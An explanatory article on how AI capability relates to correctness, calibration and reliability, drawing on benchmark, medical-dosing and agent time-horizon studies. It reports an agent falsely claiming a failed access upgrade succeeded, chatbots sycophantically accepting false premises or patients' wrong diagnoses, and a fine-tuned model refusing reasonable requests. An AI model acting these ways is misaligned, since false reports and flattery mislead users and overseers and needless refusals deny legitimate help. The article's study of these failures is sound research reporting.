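# Capability and correctness: whether more capable AI systems make fewer errors and know their own limits

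## What capability, correctness and self-knowledge mean for a language model

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do under good conditions, for example when it gets several attempts at a task. Correctness is whether a single answer or action is right. Self-knowledge, in the limited sense that researchers can measure, is how well a system's confidence tracks whether its answers are right. The term implies nothing about consciousness. These properties can improve together, but one can also improve without the others, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer. Most of the research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

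### How language models work

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished. The same question can therefore produce different answers. The model computes the probabilities with a neural network, which is made of simple connected units. Training sets the strengths of these connections, called weights.

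The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining as the stage in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions on an immense body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but does not consistently answer questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining already produces falsehoods for statistical reasons, because a model will sometimes generate a false statement when nothing distinguishes it from a true one.

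Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on people's preferences among answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it depends on a check, such as whether a mathematical result is right. The two rewards can favor different answers, since people sometimes prefer a wrong one.

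A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about a dark thing that lives up high before someone grinds it and sits dry before someone drowns it. A model without these steps answered "sugar cube" and gave a neat explanation for every line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a company's booking system, to carry out a series of actions toward a goal.

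A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. The expert survey warns of an "evaluation gap" between benchmark scores and performance in ordinary use. Benchmarks cover narrow tasks, and their questions sometimes appear in the training data. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Kalai and colleagues hold that this kind of grading keeps models guessing when they could admit ignorance.

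### One success in five attempts

Suppose a model attempts the same task five times and gets it right once. That one success shows the task is within the model's capability, but a person who asks only once will probably get a wrong answer.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, which they call pass^k. If p is 20%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 67%, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.03%. With twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 99%, though the model has not improved.

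*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that pass@k at large k indicates whether a task falls inside the model's "capability set". *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses "capability" in the same way, taking success in at least one of three trials to indicate capability and success in all three to indicate reliability. Many models' reliability scores there are only a half to a third of their capability scores. Pass@k describes the model as it stands, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that it does not predict or limit what further training could achieve.

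Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the gap on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with twenty attempts at each. An attempt passed only if the company's records ended up exactly as they should, with no extra changes. The results below are for two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra), one from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5) and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Kimi-K3).

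| Model | At least one success in 20 attempts | Average single attempt | All 20 attempts succeed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 65.4% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.1% | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 58.3% | 46.9% |

Kimi-K3 is the most capable of the four models if capability means solving a task at least once, but it is also the least dependable. GPT-6 Astra solved the fewest tasks at least once but tended to solve those every time. The estimates in the last column are somewhat high because they average each task's observed pass rate raised to the twentieth power. The actual counts show that Kimi-K3 passed 68 of the 507 tasks (13%) on all twenty attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 231 (46%). Some failures may not be the models' mistakes, because the scoring counted technical errors as failed attempts.

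A high pass@k is useful where someone can check the candidates, as *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) points out for engineering software. A customer or a clerk can usually judge the result only by the agent's closing message. Among 79,853 failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, 67% ended cleanly after a tool call that changes records, with no error in the last tool response. In another failed run, an employee asked for wider access to an internal application and the access system returned an error, but the agent still reported the upgrade as done in its closing message.

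### A drug dose and four questions

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for a safe dose of an antibiotic. The chatbot is usually right, but it sounds just as sure when it is wrong. It also has no authority to prescribe, and it might slant its answer to please the doctor. What the doctor should do depends on four questions that people often confuse: how often the chatbot is wrong, whether it can tell when it is wrong, whether the doctor should believe it, and whether it has the right goals.

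In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case. Between July and September 2025, they asked six freely available chatbots to recommend antibiotic doses for three hypothetical patients with failing kidneys. The first was a 25-year-old woman who weighed 60 kg and had produced no urine for a day. Her drug, cefepime, can leave the infection untreated if the dose is too low and poison the nervous system if it is too high.

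The chatbots' recommended doses agreed with the investigators' reading of the medical literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a system for clinicians. By this measure, only some of the chatbots were usually right. Agreement also depended on the reference used. Claude agreed with the literature in 69% of cases but with LexiComp, a common hospital drug reference, in only 28%. Experts often disagree about such patients, and three difficult cases provide little evidence about routine prescriptions or later models.

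Repeating the question gave a clearer result because it didn't require agreement on the right answer. When one investigator entered the same prompt three times, the daily dose ChatGPT gave varied by 469% on average, measured from the lowest of the three. An error rate averages over this variation, but a doctor who asks once sees only one of the possible answers.

### Being wrong and sounding sure

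To find out whether a model can tell when it is wrong, researchers commonly ask it for a stated confidence, the probability that its answer is right, and compare that with how often its answers are right. A model is calibrated if the two match, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its share of right answers, as when it states 95% confidence in each answer and gets 80% of them right.

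Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how high that confidence is overall. A chatbot that attached 85% confidence to every drug dose it gave, and got 85% of them right, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the wrong ones. If it instead attached 99% to every right dose and 95% to every wrong one, it could be badly overconfident, but a doctor who knew this pattern could separate the right doses from the wrong ones without error.

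*Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nurse licensing examination, found that DeepSeek V3 was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The model answered 202 of 237 questions correctly. It gave high confidence to 199 of the right answers and to 33 of the 35 wrong ones. Keeping only the high-confidence answers would have raised the share of right ones from 85.2% to 85.8%. With so few wrong answers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. It did find a small but statistically significant difference for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro.

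In the dosing study, Hambrick and colleagues found admissions of uncertainty in all 18 of Claude's responses and in none of ChatGPT's 18. Claude was more candid, given how often its doses were wrong, but a warning on every answer, like no warnings at all, doesn't help readers tell which doses to distrust. The working shown with the answers could also mislead. For a 10 kg child, Claude gave correct equations for clearance and half-life but then a daily dose of 320–400 mg, when the literature supported 800–1,200 mg.

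A model's stated confidence can also be less informative than the probabilities it computes. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the confidence that several older models stated with the probability that each computed for its chosen answer. Stated confidence stayed above 80 out of 100 whether the answer was right or wrong. Computed probabilities were more often above 80 when the answer was right, so the models had some ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones that their stated confidence did not reflect.

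### Standing and aims

A chatbot has no licence to prescribe. Hambrick and colleagues note that the clinician remains responsible if its advice harms a patient, and that no standard regulatory framework covers general-purpose models used for dosing. The lack of a licence does not determine whether a doctor should believe the advice, since doctors rely every day on dosing handbooks, which have no licence either. But handbooks go through validation, version control and quality assurance, which the free chatbots bypass.

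An epistemic authority is a source whose claims someone has strong reason to believe because it is better placed to know than they are. Whether a source qualifies also depends on who is asking. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten may be of little use to a hospital pharmacist with the literature open. It may help a rural doctor who has no specialist to call a great deal, but that doctor is also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

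A chatbot may also have the right information but give a different answer because the user seems to want one, which researchers call sycophancy. Human feedback is a likely source, since people give higher ratings to answers they prefer. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites work by Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants.

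*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates failing to use knowledge from lacking it by testing models on drugs that have two names. Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so a request to explain why one is safer than the other has no true answer. The group had shown earlier that the models could match such names almost perfectly, so they had the knowledge to recognize the false premise. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still wrote the false comparison in 50 out of 50 cases. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, both models refused and gave the correct reason in 47 of 50 cases.

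Newer models also give way under pressure. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients pressed a wrong diagnosis over three turns, and the models switched to it in 23% of cases, or 32% when it closely resembled the right one. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, adopted the closely resembling diagnosis in only 16% of conversations but abandoned its own leading diagnosis in 42%, so pressure can make a model drop its answer without accepting the patient's. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark of patients who push for unsafe advice, includes a dosing case in which a patient wants to combine several products that all contain acetaminophen, arguing that they cover different symptoms. Resisting a pushy patient is only part of having good aims, and whether greater knowledge leads to good aims is a separate question.

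### "It is more capable, so trust it more"

This reasoning combines several inferences. One is that a model that can solve more tasks will fail less often on a single attempt. On the business tasks, however, Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than Claude Opus 5 did but failed more often per attempt. Another is that a model with a lower overall error rate will also make fewer errors on the task at hand. Claude Opus 5 had the best average in that study, but it succeeded in 81% of attempts on retail tasks and 50% on travel bookings, where GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68%.

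A more accurate model does not necessarily report more trustworthy confidence. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 medical examination questions each. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, with 90.4% right, but fifth in calibration, with an average gap of about nine points between stated confidence and results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got slightly fewer right (88.6%) and had the smallest gap, about six points. GPT-5, however, was both more accurate and better calibrated than its smaller versions. Comparisons across companies are weaker evidence than comparisons within one model family, because different companies' models may use the 0–100 confidence scale differently.

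A model that knows more does not necessarily use what it knows for the user's good. Chen and colleagues changed this behaviour in GPT-4o-mini with almost no change in capability. They trained it on 300 examples of illogical drug requests with clear refusals, then tested it on cancer drugs that were not among the examples. Its refusals of false requests rose from 12% to 100%, while its scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed. It also became somewhat too cautious, complying with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests.

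## Whether error rates fall as capability rises

On a fixed set of questions, more capable models usually make fewer errors. But people give better models harder and longer work, so the share of wrong results can stay the same, or even rise, as models improve.

### The same questions, newer models

SimpleQA is a benchmark of factual questions, each with one short, undisputed answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-4o Search Preview, an OpenAI model that searches the web, answered 90% of the questions correctly, and that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% correctly. The share of questions that the models did not answer correctly therefore fell by about half, from 10% to 4.9%.

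Scores this close to the ceiling leave little room to compare models, so Fan and colleagues wrote 950 harder questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked follow-up questions, for three turns in all. In the first three fields, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked for each source, read its full text where it could, and marked the claim as unsupported if the source did not exist or did not support it. In programming, the judge failed a whole answer if it used a package or function that does not exist. To limit costs, the group tested 100 questions in each of the first three fields and all 200 in programming.

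The table gives the share of claims (or, in programming, of answers) that failed. Fan and colleagues call this a hallucination rate, but it is a share of what the model wrote, not of the questions it was asked.

| Model | All four fields | Research questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 92.6% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% |
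| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 92.9% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 87.3% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |

Within each company's model family, the stronger model did better, but the improvement varied by subject. Between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the failure rate fell by more than half in programming but by less than a quarter on research questions. Web search cut Opus 4.5's failure rate on research questions from 84.0% to 29.6% but slightly raised its failure rate in programming. The rates are high because the questions ask for details that few documents contain, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the same models err on everyday questions.

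With web search, Opus 4.5 got the source itself wrong in 7.0% of its research claims, down from 38.6% without it. Most of the remaining errors were of another kind: in 29.5% of claims, the cited source did not support what the model had written. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss these.

As with Claude Opus 5 on travel bookings, a model that is better on average can still be worse on some tasks. *HalluWorld* (2026) is a benchmark that compares models' statements with a reference model of an artificial world. On the twelve hardest settings of its grid tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average hallucination rate of 17.1%, by the benchmark's definition, compared with 31.1% for the older GPT-4o and 39.7% for the small GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-4o-mini in three of the twelve settings, including one where its rate was 37.5% and GPT-4o-mini's was 8.8%. GPT-5.4-mini,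 another small model, averaged 34.1%, which is worse than GPT-4o even though GPT-5.4-mini is much newer.

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The larger models of that time repeated more of them than the smaller ones did, probably because pretraining teaches models to predict what people write, and a model that does this better also reproduces widespread mistakes more faithfully. Developers have since added much more post-training, some of which directly rewards correct answers.

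Fan and colleagues found the opposite trend from TruthfulQA, but they studied invented details, not popular misconceptions, so their results do not show that the effect TruthfulQA found has disappeared. They also cite Ravichander and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models generally hallucinate less on tasks that call for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks where the model should decline.

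### Mistakes in the answer key

A measured error rate includes the grader's errors. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are thought to be faulty, so a model that knew every answer would score only about 97%.

The fewer errors a model makes, the more its score depends on the quality of the answer key. If a share f of the questions have faulty keys, a model's true error rate is e, and every faulty question counts as a miss, the measured error rate is f + (1 − f)e. With f at 3%, a model that is truly wrong 20% of the time appears to be wrong 22.4% of the time, a minor difference. But if a model's true error rate halves from 2% to 1%, the measured rate only falls from 4.9% to 4.0%. GPT-5's measured 4.9% would fit a true rate of about 2%. A faulty key can also hide errors, since a model that has learned the same mistake gets credit for it.

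HalluHard uses an automated judge instead of an answer key. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of judgments about whether a source supported a claim, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. Disagreement on that scale could explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 (60.0%) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (61.9%), but it cannot easily explain the gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2.

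### Longer answers contain more claims

Models usually made fewer errors when they reasoned before answering, but errors did not fall steadily with more reasoning. On the legal questions, 46.4% of GPT-5.2's claims failed with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high effort. Opus 4.5's failure rate barely changed, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high effort. The versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning had almost the same average failure rate over the four fields.

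Fan and colleagues' explanation is that models with stronger reasoning write longer and more detailed answers, which contain more claims that can be wrong. Opus 4.5's answers yielded 1,184 claims at low effort and 1,454 at high effort. Multiplying by the failure rates gives about 547 unsupported claims at low effort and 651 at high effort, a rise of 19% even though the rate fell slightly. The difference between the full answers may be larger, because the group took at most five claims from each one. The number of supported claims also rose, from about 637 to 803, but a lawyer who must find every mistake before filing a brief would still have more mistakes to find.

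Whether longer answers count as worse depends on whether graders score whole answers or individual claims. If each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is entirely right 60% of the time and an answer with twenty claims 36% of the time. The error rate per claim is 5% in both.

### Better models get harder work

Suppose model A errs on 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while model B errs on 5% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. B is better at both. Each model's overall error rate is the average of its two rates, weighted by its shares of easy and hard tasks.

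| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall, if 90% of the work is easy | Overall, if 50% is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 15% | 35% |
| B | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 22.5% |

When the work is mostly easy, A errs 15% of the time and B errs 8.5% of the time. When half of the work is hard, A errs 35% of the time and B errs 22.5% of the time. If an office that uses A mostly for easy work buys B and, because B is better, makes half of the work hard, its error rate rises from 15% to 22.5%. Someone who looked only at the office's records would conclude that the new model was worse.

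According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that these numbers do not depend on the models alone, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, a possibility that is hard to rule out in practice.

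The bias could make the agents look worse than they are if staff grew more ambitious, or better if staff learned what the agents do well. The effect could be large, because the agents succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run and serve models. A researcher who switched from delegating the first kind of job to the second would see failures rise from 21% to 75% without any change in the agent.

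### Small errors add up over many steps

Task length has a similar effect to repeated attempts. An agent that must get n independent steps right, each with probability p, succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it about 90% of the time.

A tenfold cut in the error rate per step therefore lets an agent take on tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success. An agent with 99% reliability per step fails about 9.6% of ten-step tasks, and an agent with 99.9% reliability fails about 9.5% of 100-step tasks. If users respond to the better agent by assigning it 200-step tasks, it will fail about 18% of the time, nearly twice as often as the old agent did on ten-step tasks.

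METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps.

However, real steps are not independent. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later turns, since the model reads its own earlier mistakes along with the rest of the conversation. Error rates rose from turn to turn on the legal questions but fell in programming, apparently because conversations there started with a broad request and narrowed to a specific function or bug.

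Agents can also notice and repair a mistake, so one bad step doesn't have to make the task fail. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growing length of the tasks that agents complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### The half-life model

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. Both horizons are in human working time, and the agent itself usually spends much less. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

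Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, whatever it has already done. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives an agent a half-life, just as a radioactive isotope has one. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

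S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Under this model, the agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

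Ord took the rough fit as a hint about why agents fail. Long tasks might consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can end the attempt, and agents might be poor at recovering from an early mistake. He did not claim that the hazard rate was exactly constant or that the pattern would hold for other kinds of tasks.

The table compares the model's prediction with the estimates METR made when each system was new. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum comment that links to METR's report. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. METR put that model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes.

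| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, METR | METR's 80% horizon divided by its 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 290 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more than three times too high for Opus 4.5. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. If the estimates are right, someone who needed the model to succeed four times in five would have seen almost no improvement.

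### What the 27 minutes may mean

METR does not measure the 80% horizon separately. It fits a single curve to an agent's results on tasks of all lengths and reads both horizons from that curve, whose formula is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Setting S(t) to 80% gives t/h = 4^(−1/β), so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends only on β. Zhao (2026) uses this relation as a check on such curves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The half-life model's ratio of 0.322 corresponds to a β of about 1.22, while the ratio for Opus 4.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.58, a much flatter curve.

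A curve can be flat because an agent fails many short tasks or because it succeeds at some very long ones. Unexpected successes on long tasks can raise the 50% horizon while lowering the 80% horizon. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that METR saw Opus 4.5 fail a fifth of its half-hour tasks. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had affected its measurements, and the figures in the table predate that correction.

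If the flat curve is real, one explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. An agent that has understood the problem and set up its tools may have got past the part where it was most likely to fail. Ord adopted this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after reanalysing METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds a number k to the half-life model. The hazard rate falls over the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

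A k of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 44 minutes, much nearer to 27 than the half-life model's 93. The human value would put it at about 14 minutes. Ord had therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, and was puzzled when the estimate was close to that of other agents. He suspected noise, since there is little data on any single model.

The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as in the example of models A and B. Suppose an agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks at every length and eight hours on the other half. The hazard rate is constant within each task, but across all tasks the agent's 50% horizon is about 56 minutes and its 80% horizon about 10.5 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The agent appears to become more reliable during long tasks only because the tasks it has not yet failed are mostly the easy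 ones. Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

METR's data contain clear signs of such differences. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

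Zhao proves that a curve like METR's, however precisely measured, cannot show which explanation is right. Tasks with rising hazard rates can produce the same curve, and unless it is steep (β above 1), tasks with constant hazard rates can too. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. Zhao compares the curve for one success with the curve for two successes out of two. Requiring two successes halves every horizon if the hazard rate is constant within each task, and shrinks every horizon by at least half if the average hazard rate falls as a task goes on.

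In METR's public data, no model's results clearly showed the larger shrinkage that a falling hazard rate could produce. For the five frontier models in METR's older data release, the horizons shrank by less than half, which counts against a falling hazard rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's method also relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, such as that difficulty is distributed in the same way among short and long tasks. Even the clearer results could mean either that agents become more likely to fail as they go on or that human working time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Zhao concludes that experiments would have to observe the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations.

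The half-life model therefore does not fit the success curve, but this does not show that agents recover well from mistakes. The two explanations call for different responses from users. If failures are accidents that can happen on any task, shorter tasks and second attempts help. But if an agent reliably fails a third of the tasks of a given length, trying again will not help much, and the user has to find out which tasks those are. The next section covers this difference between inconsistent and repeated errors.

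### Reliability beyond 80%

Much work needs a success rate far above 80%, and estimates at those higher rates differ widely. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the curve through METR's two figures implies about seven seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull distribution and METR's curve fit the data about equally well but differ by a factor of twenty in their 99% horizons, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

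METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also change the result, just as a faulty answer key distorts the measurement of a low error rate. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been similar to each other.

In *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect that raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as raising it from 90% to 99%. They think that agents acting alone where mistakes have serious consequences need reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%.

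### Longer and messier tasks

By May 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best agents, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, 2026, it published an update with a new set of tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account based on reporting by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is these models' 50% horizon, they would still fail half of the tasks of that length.

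The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, so errors may fall more slowly on tasks that call for judgment.

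Tests on ordinary work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This criticism applies to the extrapolations and does not show that errors on METR's own tasks have stopped falling.

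Part of the gap comes from the grading. METR found in earlier work that agents perform substantially worse when the grader judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A colleague may still send back code that passes every test.

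## Inconsistent errors and systematic errors

Two models with the same error rate can fail in different ways. Suppose a stable model always fails the same 20 of 100 questions and always gets the other 80 right, while an erratic model fails each question one time in five. Asking again never corrects the stable model's mistakes, but it often corrects the erratic model's.

### Voting among five runs

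A user could run each model five times and accept an answer only if at least three runs give it. The stable model still fails 20% of the questions. If the runs are independent, the erratic model fails a question only when at least three of the five runs go wrong, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

Majority voting favors the answer a model gives most often, so it can reduce accuracy when that answer is wrong. If a model gets a question right in 20% of runs, a majority vote over five independent runs is right only 5.8% of the time.

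A measure called outcome consistency distinguishes the two models. If p is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its score is the average over all tasks. The stable model scores 1, because p is always 0 or 1. The erratic model scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A model that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.

A consistent answer can still be wrong, and all of the stable model's failures are of this kind. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Participants in a university course had put each question to OpenAI models 50 times. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, was less consistent but right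 slightly more often (52% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1).

Agreement between runs correlated with correctness for every model Ding tested, though only weakly, and it was more useful when a model reasoned first. With step-by-step reasoning, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how often newer models err.

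### Fifteen agents, five runs per task

An airline's AI agent might approve a refund in three runs out of five and refuse it in the other two, so customers with the same claim would be treated differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency, along with other aspects of reliability, in agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

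The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent talks with a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the 26 verified ones.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The group set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load. The group also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2 and changed the format of the data. Afterwards, it asked the agents how confident they were. A language model checked the transcripts for broken rules.

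Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, a score that averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agents' confidence. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when given the same instructions in different words.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models also broke the airline's rules less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

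Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs diverge more. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order, and their computing use varied widely.

Scores on the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton group's online leaderboard, qualify this picture. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks and had an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate completed 80.0% and had a reliability of 0.85. Accuracy therefore rose almost fivefold while reliability rose by less than a quarter. But reliability started much closer to its maximum, and the contrast is smaller when measured by distance from a perfect score. That distance shrank by about half for reliability and about three quarters for accuracy.

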